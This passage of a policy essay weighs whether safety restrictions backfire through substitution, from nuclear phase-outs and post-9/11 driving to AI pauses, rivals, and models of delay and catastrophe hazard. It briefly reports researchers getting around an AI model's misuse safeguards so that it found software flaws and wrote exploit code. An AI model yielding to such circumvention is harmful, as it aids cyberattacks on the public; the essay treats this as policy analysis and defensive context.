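The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, is a simpler comparison because it generated its own electricity and had few alternatives to coal. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, regulators inspected nuclear plants more strictly. In 1985 TVA shut down both of its nuclear plants for several years. A drought had limited the supply from hydroelectric dams. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini,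 2014) found that coal replaced the lost nuclear electricity one for one.

Some coal plants had to increase output much more than others, so Severnini compared births in the counties around those plants with births in counties where coal generation hardly changed. In the most polluted counties, average birth weight fell by about 134 grams, or 5.4 percent according to the published results reported in Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns*. Severnini found no statistically significant effect where the concentration of airborne particles stayed below 50 micrograms per cubic metre.

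These results show that the substitute did harm, but they don't show that the shutdown did more harm than good. That would require comparing the loss of birth weight with the reduced chance of a meltdown on a common scale. Inspectors identified 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and an outside review concluded that the company could not safely shut down Sequoyah's reactors in an accident. Closing these plants therefore probably reduced the risk of an accident by more than the average safety record of nuclear power would suggest.

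### Using less electricity

Japan got about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima accident. By May 2012 it had taken every reactor off the grid. Fossil fuels replaced much of the lost supply, but electricity became more expensive, and the government urged people to use less.

In a 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared how deadly cold weather was in regions with larger and smaller price increases. They estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, home to 28 percent of the population, because people heated their homes less. They concluded that halting nuclear power had killed more people than the accident itself.

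That comparison should use the number of deaths that later accidents at the remaining reactors would have caused. The Fukushima accident had already happened, so no shutdown could prevent it, and its death toll is only a rough guide to the toll of later accidents.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) examines Japan's energy-saving campaigns, which asked people to set air conditioners to 28°C or use fans instead. The targets varied with each region's reliance on nuclear power. Tokyo's was 15 percent in the summer of 2011, while Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had no target. Extreme temperatures killed more people where the targets were higher, especially in summer, and He and Tanaka estimate that the campaigns caused about 7,710 premature deaths a year.

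If the effect in the 21 cities held nationwide, higher prices would have caused about 1,140 deaths a year, less than a sixth of He and Tanaka's figure. He and Tanaka calculate that prices account for only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in consumption, which explains part of the gap. It may also explain why Neidell and colleagues found extra deaths in winter but not in summer, when the campaigns were most intense. But the larger estimate uses targets for only ten power regions over five years, and anything else that made heat more dangerous in the regions that had relied on nuclear power could distort it.

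Much of this harm came from how Japan handled the shortage. A government could have closed the same reactors with fewer deaths by asking offices and factories to save electricity and telling elderly people to keep cool.

### Whether renewables filled the gap

Defenders of the German decision reply that wind and solar power have since replaced the reactors. Fossil-fuel generation fell from 174.6 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2018 to 94.2 billion in the first half of 2026, as Wehrmann (2026) reports in *Germany nearly halves fossil fuel use for electricity between 2018 and 2026*. Renewables supplied 59.1 percent of the electricity generated in Germany in that second period.

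These figures do not settle the matter. Fossil generation fell by 80 billion kilowatt-hours over the eight years, while renewable output rose by only about a quarter, or roughly 27 billion. Most of the fossil decline came from Germany generating less electricity, as it used less and went from exporting power to importing it. Coal still supplied 22.4 percent of Germany's electricity in 2025, according to osna.fm's *Coal Power Plummets to Historic Low in Germany*. Reactors that had stayed open could have displaced some of that coal.

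The reply would be stronger if the phase-out had caused Germany to build renewables it would not otherwise have built. Those extra wind farms and solar panels would count as a safe substitute, with a k close to zero. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear output until at least 2019, even after the study allowed for faster investment in renewables. The study's model is better at predicting how existing plants run than what a country would have built under another policy, so the long-run effect is still uncertain.

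*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, gives a much higher estimate, attributing 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the policy. The estimate depends on how much coal the reactors would have displaced over fifteen years. The carbon figure is especially doubtful as a measure of net harm, because the European Union caps carbon dioxide from power plants, though not soot, and extra carbon emissions in Germany can force cuts elsewhere.

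### Valuing the accidents that did not happen

By the usual statistics, replacing nuclear power with coal causes many more deaths. The website Our World in Data estimates deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) at about 25 for coal and 0.03 for nuclear power, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. That makes k about 800, so closing a reactor backfires if coal replaces even 0.2 percent of its output. Modern filters make German coal power cleaner than the average used here, and a future reactor accident could be worse than any so far. But even if nuclear power were 100 times as deadly as its record suggests, k would be about 8, and closing a reactor would still backfire if coal replaced 13 percent of its output.

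If the German closures caused 550 deaths a year, half the figure in the 2019 working paper, they would have to prevent more than 550 expected deaths a year from accidents to save lives overall. United Nations agencies projected in 2005 that radiation from Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. The closures would reach the 550-death threshold only if the closed reactors, about half of Germany's nuclear capacity, would otherwise have had an accident of that size roughly every seven years.

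Jarvis and colleagues therefore conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the benefits of the phase-out to exceed its costs. Yet 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that they may have lacked information, since a reactor accident is easy to picture but nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

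Some supporters of the phase-out may have valued the risks differently. A large accident could make part of a crowded country uninhabitable for decades, and a person can reasonably care more about that than about the same number of deaths spread over many years. Such preferences could make the phase-out worthwhile to its supporters, but the evidence still points clearly to more deaths during the years when coal was the main substitute.

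### Driving instead of flying

People also substitute when no law requires it. After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying and some drove instead. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that driving the length of an average non-stop flight was about 65 times as likely to kill a traveller as flying, even with the four hijacked planes included. At that ratio, avoiding planes would increase deaths if people replaced more than 1.5 percent of the avoided flights with car trips. Flying would have been as dangerous as driving only if attacks on the scale of September 2001 had happened about once a month.

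The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal road crashes in each month after the September 11 attacks with the average for the same month in the previous five years. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he estimated that 353 people died in the last three months of 2001 because travellers drove instead of flying. In a 2006 paper, he estimated that there were about 1,600 such deaths over twelve months, around six times the number of people on the four hijacked planes.

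A five-year average is a crude estimate of what would have happened otherwise, since weather, the economy and drinking also affect crashes. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2009) controlled for several such factors and got a larger figure, 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in total. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) disputed the cause. They found that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, where offences involving alcohol or drugs also increased, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

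In 2012, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer compared states to test whether substituting driving for flying or stress better explained the extra traffic deaths after the September 11 attacks. Deaths rose most where driving had increased most. Being close to New York explained some of the increase in driving, but the supply of highways and cars explained more. This supports substitution as the main cause without ruling out stress. The number of extra deaths is still uncertain by a factor of about two.

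### How often the offset exceeds one

The cases of nuclear power and the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks are famous partly because their outcomes look perverse, so they provide little evidence of how often restrictions backfire. Researchers have studied carbon leakage, energy rebound and risk compensation far more systematically.

The carbon leakage estimates that Chen and colleagues pooled averaged 27 percent, and only one model in the IPCC's review produced an estimate above 100 percent. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) reviewed an earlier set of studies and found a typical range of 5 to 25 percent, with a mean of 14. Evidence on firms' actual behavior suggests even less leakage. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no sign that the European carbon market had moved manufacturing emissions abroad, though free permits protected many of the firms.

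Estimates of energy rebound are higher and more disputed. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2013) concluded that people's own responses undo 5 to 30 percent of the expected savings, and no more than 60 percent once effects on the wider economy are included. Paul Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies and judged that economy-wide rebound may exceed half of the expected savings. Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern (2021) estimated it at around 100 percent in the United States, the level above which efficiency gains increase energy use.

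People sometimes take more risks when a safety device protects them, but this risk compensation usually offsets only a small part of the device's benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that American seat belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets, of which 18 did not support risk compensation and only two clearly supported it. Antilock brakes are a well-known exception. Munich taxis fitted with them in the 1980s had about as many accidents as taxis without them.

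| Effect | Typical offset ratio | High estimates | Above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon leakage | 0.14 to 0.27 | 0.90 in pooled studies, 1.30 in one other model | Rarely, and only in models |
| Energy rebound | 0.05 to 0.60 | About 1 for a whole economy | Disputed |
| Risk compensation | Near 0 for belts and helmets | About 1 for antilock brakes in taxis | Rarely |

These ratios don't apply to every restriction. A tonne of carbon does the same damage to the climate wherever a factory emits it, so k is 1 for carbon leakage, and a restriction backfires only if it raises emissions abroad by more than it cuts them at home. For a restriction on a relatively safe technology, k can be in the tens or hundreds, so even a little substitution can make the restriction backfire.

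Nobody has taken a representative sample of safety restrictions and counted the share that backfired. The published cases are probably not representative. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued in 2002 that analysts look much harder for the harmful side effects of regulation than for the helpful ones.

### What makes substitution harmful

Substitution increases the risk only if the alternative is more dangerous than what it replaces, and often it is safer. In 1995 Sri Lanka banned the most toxic pesticides, which many people had used to kill themselves, and in 1998 it banned another, endosulfan. Farmers switched to less toxic products, and although poisonings continued, far fewer were fatal. David Gunnell and colleagues (2007) counted 19,769 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years, and the decline did not match trends in unemployment, alcohol misuse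 or the civil war. Almost all the farming demand moved to other pesticides, so s was close to 1, but k was low enough for the ban to save many lives.

Sometimes an alternative is safer in one respect and harmful in another. After the 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, manufacturers eventually replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons. These do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.

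Substitution also requires a readily available alternative. TVA could replace its reactors immediately because it had coal plants with spare capacity. Heroin was similarly available in August 2010, when the maker of the painkiller OxyContin made the pills harder to crush and inject. Heroin deaths began to climb the following month. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) found that heroin deaths rose more where the drug had been easier to get, and that they replaced the opioid deaths the change prevented, with an offset ratio of about one.

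Alternatives can become safer or more dangerous over time, which changes the ratio. As Germany replaces coal with wind and solar power, the yearly harm from closing its reactors should shrink. In the OxyContin case, the alternative became more dangerous. David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2021) found that the new demand helped illegal drug markets grow and move to fentanyl, which pushed total overdose deaths above what they would otherwise have been.

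Substitution does more harm when people still want the same amount of whatever the restricted activity provided. After bombs on commuter trains killed nearly 200 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains. Alejandro López-Rousseau (2005) found no matching increase in driving or in fatal crashes, which suggests that many people stayed at home instead. Skipping a journey is rarely dangerous, but some people in Japan died after going without heating and air conditioning.

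## Whether restricting careful AI developers helps less careful ones

A common objection to restricting AI development is that careful companies will obey while careless ones take over the work. The objection has four premises:

1. The restriction mostly binds careful developers.
2. The work moves elsewhere instead of stopping.
3. The developers who take it up are less careful.
4. Those developers can build AI as capable as the restricted ones would have built.

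The restriction raises the risk only if s × k is above one, where s is the share of the work that moves to other developers and k is how many times as dangerous that work is there as it was before. A restriction can therefore lower the risk even if all four premises are partly true of it.

### The argument since 2023

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) gave an early and detailed version of the argument, responding to an open letter calling for a pause. Belrose thought it very unlikely that every important country would agree to stop, so a realistic pause would cover the United States and some allies. Belrose predicted that secret labs in those countries would then train models on computers abroad. Belrose also expected the researchers who cared least about safety to join companies in other countries, perhaps remotely, and governments outside the pause to invest heavily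 to try to overtake the countries that had paused. Belrose opposed a worldwide pause too, because enforcing it might require a global government that could become a permanent tyranny.

The essay assumes that AI not covered by the pause would keep improving, but somewhat more slowly. This is an important concession because it means some of the work would stop.

A commenter on Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire (guest post)* said that the main question was whether other countries would join a pause. The commenter also rejected Belrose's claim that supporters of a pause carry the burden of proof, arguing that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. On another forum, a critic commenting on *AI pause will likely backfire* described a pause as a stop-gap that would make stronger international regulation possible. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap does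 not bring about an international agreement, and that its supporters must consider what happens without one.

Both sides could be right, depending on how likely other countries are to join a pause. Suppose the offset ratio is 1.5 if they stay out and −0.5 if they join. The pause then lowers the expected hazard if they are more than 25 percent likely to join.

Later versions of the argument, such as OpenAI's 2025 warning about state AI laws, put more weight on China. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. Neither they nor Belrose estimates how much AI work would move elsewhere.

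### Whom a restriction binds

The premise that restrictions mostly bind careful developers is stronger for voluntary pledges than for general laws. A pledge binds only the companies that make it, which are probably among the more careful, whereas a law binds every developer in the country, including the reckless ones. To argue that a national law helps less careful developers, a critic would have to claim instead that the country's developers are on average more careful than those abroad.

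A government can also restrict a single company, as the United States did in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.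 Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone but kept its older models available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and repair them, and to help write standards for later models.

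The order probably removed little danger while it lasted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. The order may have done more good afterward, when Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

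The case somewhat supports the premise that restrictions fall on careful developers. Anthropic had warned loudly about what its model could do and had built safeguards to contain it, and a flaw in those safeguards led to the order. Models that could do the same things but had weaker safeguards stayed on sale. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon. If governments mainly restrict the companies that report danger, other companies will learn to report less.

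But there are other explanations. Fable 5 was unusually capable, and Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Whether users moved to Chinese models

Many commentators concluded that the order had driven customers to Chinese companies. One widely repeated claim was that four of the five most popular models in the first two weeks of June were Chinese. Sureka, in *Washington export curbs on Anthropic models lift competitive pressure from Chinese AI*, attributes the figure to a Financial Times article, which took it from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send work to many competing models. The order arrived on the evening of June 12, so the figure mostly reflects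 usage before the order. Digital Today links the Chinese lead in that period to price. Several American companies had switched from flat subscriptions to charging by the *token*, a small unit of text, and business customers had begun to limit their spending.

OpenRouter traffic figures for the rest of June, taken from the blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) and grouped here, suggest that Z.ai, a Beijing company, did not take Anthropic's lost share with its GLM-5.2 model. The post concluded that it did.

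| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Companies not listed | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Anthropic's share fell by about three percentage points after the week of the order, but the combined share of the five Chinese companies also fell, from 67.6 to 65.8 percent. Z.ai seems to have taken most of its new share from its Chinese rivals. Its gain was also smaller than it appears in the table, because the zeros leave out an older model, GLM-5.1, which had between 1 and 2 percent of the traffic.

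The timing also points to Z.ai's product launch more than to the order. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* dates the start of GLM-5.2's release to 13 June, the day after the order, and Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight in response. GLM-5.2 was not in use on OpenRouter until 16 June, so if the order had sent users to Z.ai, traffic to GLM-5.1 should have risen at once. Instead it fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to 42 billion on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday, and was still at 50 billion on Monday. It jumped on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2.

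Chinese models were gaining American customers long before June. According to Quartz (2026), their share of American companies' OpenRouter tokens rose from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025 to more than 30 percent in every week from early February 2026, with a peak of 46 percent. OpenRouter reported that they cost 60 to 90 percent less than the leading American models. In June the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude requests to DeepSeek to cut costs, according to its chief executive.

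eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the share higher, at roughly 60 percent in late July. Some of the increase could be a delayed reaction to the order, since customers had just seen the government withdraw a product without notice. But it could also come from GLM-5.2's low price or a difference in the two reports' counting methods.

OpenRouter is also an unusual part of the market. Its *AI Model Rankings* (2026), which in September had seven Chinese models in the top ten, excludes what customers buy directly from developers. Token counts also exaggerate the importance of cheap models, because a dollar buys more tokens from them. Spending data show much less movement. In July, 43.5 percent of American businesses paid Anthropic, 1.1 percentage points more than in June, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which the spending-management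 company Ramp based on its own records. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July, according to Ramp data cited in Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, but has since recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. Anthropic therefore lost some business for a few weeks, but there is no good evidence that the order caused a lasting move to Chinese models. Eighteen days may have been too short to cause such a move. Big companies are slow to switch, as Chen and Soni report, though start-ups move faster.

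Even if many ordinary customers switched to less careful developers, the danger might not increase much, because a company that uses GLM-5.2 to write an accounting program is no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one that uses Claude. Switching matters more if the customers are attackers looking for a model with weaker safeguards, or if customers' payments help a less careful developer build a more powerful model.

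### Whether development would move

The June order restricted who could use two finished models, so it provides little evidence about Belrose's main concern, which is where the work of building new models would go. No country has paused frontier development, so nobody has observed what happens when one does.

Some of the routes Belrose described look harder now than they did in 2023. A secret lab would need access to an enormous data centre to train a leading model, and its owners would have to hide it or find a foreign government willing to protect it. Researchers can move more easily. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Kahn quotes, predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China, but no figures show that they did. If the least careful researchers left, as Belrose expected, their old companies would become somewhat safer. Their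 moves would then add risk only to the extent that their work was more dangerous in the new jobs than it would have been in the old ones.

Foreign governments could also respond with money, though China was already investing heavily in AI.

### How careful the rivals are

Much of the argument assumes that whoever picks up the work will be less careful. This is very likely for an illegal lab, which could not submit to outside testing without revealing itself. Whether Chinese companies would be less careful may depend on the danger in question. Many of China's AI rules protect official ideology, and those rules do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

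The clearest difference concerns misuse. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download the model and run it without its developer's safeguards. No government can recall those copies. When the Amazon researchers found a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could withdraw the model and fix the flaw. The difference is more between open and closed models than between countries, since American companies publish weights too.

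### Whether rivals can match American models

A careless developer with a weaker model may be less dangerous than a careful one with a stronger model, so the objection depends heavily on how capable the rivals' models can become. China is well behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At equal efficiency, a training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take more than 14 months at the Chinese site. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

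The comparison covers only two sites, and a developer can combine several data centres or rent computers abroad. Catching up also takes less computation than leading, because others have already found out what works.

The models are closer than the data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Quartz, put the gap between models at six to nine months. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 came third on one test of how well models carry out long tasks, behind Fable 5 (rated 1,587) and Claude Opus 4.8 (1,356). On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would win at least 79 percent of direct comparisons with GLM-5.2. By mid-September, OpenRouter's page showed Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of a general index of AI ability, at 53.4 each. The tie may not mean much, because a second entry for the same Chinese model scored only 45.4.

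Rivals that nearly match American models today might progress more slowly if American companies stopped improving theirs. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called *distillation*, and adopt methods that American researchers discover. They could also steal American models, because American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign government. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would have less to copy or steal.

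The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Taking twelve months to cover that distance instead of four to eight would mean that Chinese progress was one-third to two-thirds slower. The offset would then be negative if this slowdown removed more hazard than the displaced work added.

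The Project does not explain how it arrived at the year, and it favours slowing down. But American developers clearly take copying seriously. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had designed limits on Fable 5 to keep Chinese labs out, though Western researchers protested most strongly and the company soon made some concessions. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, which suggests that the Chinese company depends less on American hardware, but not that it could do without American ideas. Chinese companies also make their own discoveries, and might make more if they had nobody to follow.

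### Building capacity before restricting

Winter and Bullock would avoid most of these problems by not restricting AI development yet. Under their approach, *radical optionality*, governments would avoid heavy regulation in the short term while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. Governments would require developers to report on their models and undergo audits. They would also test models themselves, hire far more experts, protect employees who report dangers, and help companies protect their models from theft. Winter and Bullock favour rules that an agency can update quickly, and would not let Congress override state AI laws until it has a federal policy to replace them.

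These measures give developers little reason to move, so s should be close to zero. But their direct effect is small until a government acts on what it learns. Better security is an exception because it could reduce danger immediately by keeping powerful models away from less careful developers.

The June order shows why preparation is useful. Winter and Bullock had warned two months earlier that an unprepared government might regulate clumsily. The Commerce Department then sent a letter that did not explain the danger. The letter concerned a weakness that Anthropic says many other models shared. A government with a strong testing agency and an established procedure could have compared the models first and asked for a repair. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a clear legal process.

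The main weakness of the approach is that somebody must decide when to stop preparing and start restricting. The AI Futures Project warns that a government that plans to wait for a particular level of AI might change its mind, or might recognise that level only after developers had passed it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge another risk, that officials may use new powers too readily. They say elected bodies should supervise the regulators, and they leave out broad emergency powers because a government could abuse them. The two positions overlap, since the AI Futures Project also wants governments to build up auditing and testing now.

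### A range for the offset

Nobody has measured s or k for AI, so any range is a judgment. Plausible ranges are 0.1 to 0.5 for s and 1 to 3 for k. Estimates of carbon leakage for factories average between 0.14 and 0.27. Software and researchers move more easily than factories, which points to a higher s, but scarce chips limit how much work rivals can take on. A k of 1 fits careless rivals who are too far behind to do more harm than the developers they replace, and a k of 3 fits careless rivals who nearly keep up.

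The product s × k then ranges from 0.1 to 1.5. Restrictions can backfire only if both values are fairly high, with s above one-third and k above 2.

If a restriction also slows rivals who depend on American models, that slowdown counts in its favor. Suppose again that careful developers and everyone else each carry a cumulative hazard of 0.10, and that a restriction lowers the careful developers' hazard by 0.06. If weaker American models also lower the hazard elsewhere by 0.03, the offset ratio falls by 0.03 / 0.06, or 0.5.

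| Case | s | k | s × k | Reduction from dependence | Offset ratio | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | – | – | – | – | – | 18.1% |
| Little work moves; rivals depend on US models | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 11.0% |
| Middle case | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 14.4% |
| Much work moves to careless rivals who depend on US models | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 18.1% |
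| Much work moves to careless, independent rivals | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 20.5% |

Most of this range favours restriction, but there is a real chance that it would backfire. Where a restriction falls in the range depends on its design. A ban on serving foreign customers gives them an immediate reason to switch to other suppliers and does little to slow development. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring American companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers. This would slow development while letting customers keep the products they already use, at least until foreign models became better.

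The benefit from rivals' dependence would be temporary. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after an American halt and would then have nothing left to copy. A restriction that slowed Chinese developers during its first few months could therefore backfire if the United States alone kept it in place for several years.

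## When delay itself adds danger

Slowing AI development can raise the risk of catastrophe even if no rival takes advantage of the delay, because dangerous systems that already exist stay dangerous while their developers wait. The direct effect of slowing down includes this added exposure, so it can be harmful even before anyone else responds.

### State hazard and step hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State hazard* comes from having a system of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates for as long as the system exists. *Step hazard* comes with each advance, because nobody yet knows how a newly trained, stronger model will behave. It depends on the size of the advance, not on how long the advance takes.

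Suppose today's systems carry a hazard of 0.01 a month, and building the next generation adds a one-time hazard of 0.05. If developers build it after six months, the cumulative hazard is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. If they wait a year, it is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. The delay adds six months of state hazard from today's systems and leaves the step hazard of building the next generation unchanged. Waiting can lower the total only if something improves in the meantime, such as knowledge of how to make AI safe.

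The same reasoning applies to other technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero. In an earlier version, they explain that faster growth shortens the time a society spends at each level of technology, and that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. But their argument concerns all technologies speeding up together, so it does not show that speeding up AI alone would be safer.

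Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. Many of these dangers look small compared with the risk from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that a year's delay would lower the risk from AI by about 1 percent and raise the risk from natural disasters by only 0.0001 percent. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 percent a year. The comparison leaves out engineered pandemics, which could be a larger danger.

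### The value of a month

The *value of a month* is the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. For a short pause in development, Gan calculates it as

value of a month = m × A − w

where A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is roughly the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the monthly state hazard of the systems that exist during the pause. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the value is −w, so delay only adds danger. The value is positive when m is greater than w / A.

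Gan applies this to the 18-month takeoff that carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed. In that scenario, m is 0.086.

| Months into the takeoff | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of waiting a month (w) | Value of a month | Value if research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | +0.117 | −0.002 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | +0.088 | −0.018 |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.088 | −0.009 | −0.088 |
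| 18 | 0 | 0.598 | −0.598 | −0.598 |

Waiting adds little risk at the start, because the first systems are not very dangerous and nearly all the hazard comes later. The first month of delay would be worthwhile even if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as assumed. By month 16, the existing system is so dangerous that another month of exposure adds more risk than the research removes.

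Gan derived the value of m from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict system of risk limits could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. The derivation treats that system as a one-year pause. Nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes, so the scenario cannot show that delay is worthwhile in reality.

If safety research achieved nothing, a long slowdown could do considerable harm. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent. Requiring companies to do their AI research with models that are 21 months old raises the probability to about 92 percent, because it slows development most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

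In the model of three racing companies, Gan finds that a month of delay has positive value at racing speed, but negative value at every speed if safety research achieves nothing. More productive research does not always make delay more valuable, because very productive research soon leaves little hazard to remove. Bostrom similarly finds, when calculating the best date to launch superintelligence, that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch.

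### Pausing early or late

The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in the takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI is better able to help with safety research. Gan's figures support an early pause instead. One reason is that Gan assumes the danger ends when the takeoff does, so knowledge gained at the very end comes too late to reduce it. If the danger continued after the takeoff, a late delay could be worthwhile.

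Gan also assumes in the basic scenario that safety research is equally productive throughout and that early lessons still apply to later systems. If research instead becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a one-year pause is about nine months in. Pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. Either change alone moves the best date by about two months at most. An early pause is therefore only slightly worse than a later one, even under assumptions that favour waiting.

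Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the actual system, followed by diminishing returns. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. This advice takes into account the harm of delay as well as the risk of catastrophe, and it reflects a choice to count only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom also warns that pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later.

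### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

A *risk ceiling* limits the hazard developers may create each month. The AI Futures Project gives 1 percent per company as an example. Developers under a ceiling must slow down until they know how to proceed safely, so the delay could be very long if safety research goes badly. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a government could promise both a ceiling and a limit on delay.

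In Gan's scenario, the ceiling on state hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Development may finish at most 12 months late, which is 30 months after the takeoff begins. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, and it would have to be halved about 5.84 times to get down to the ceiling. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes about 2.94 months, so the reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

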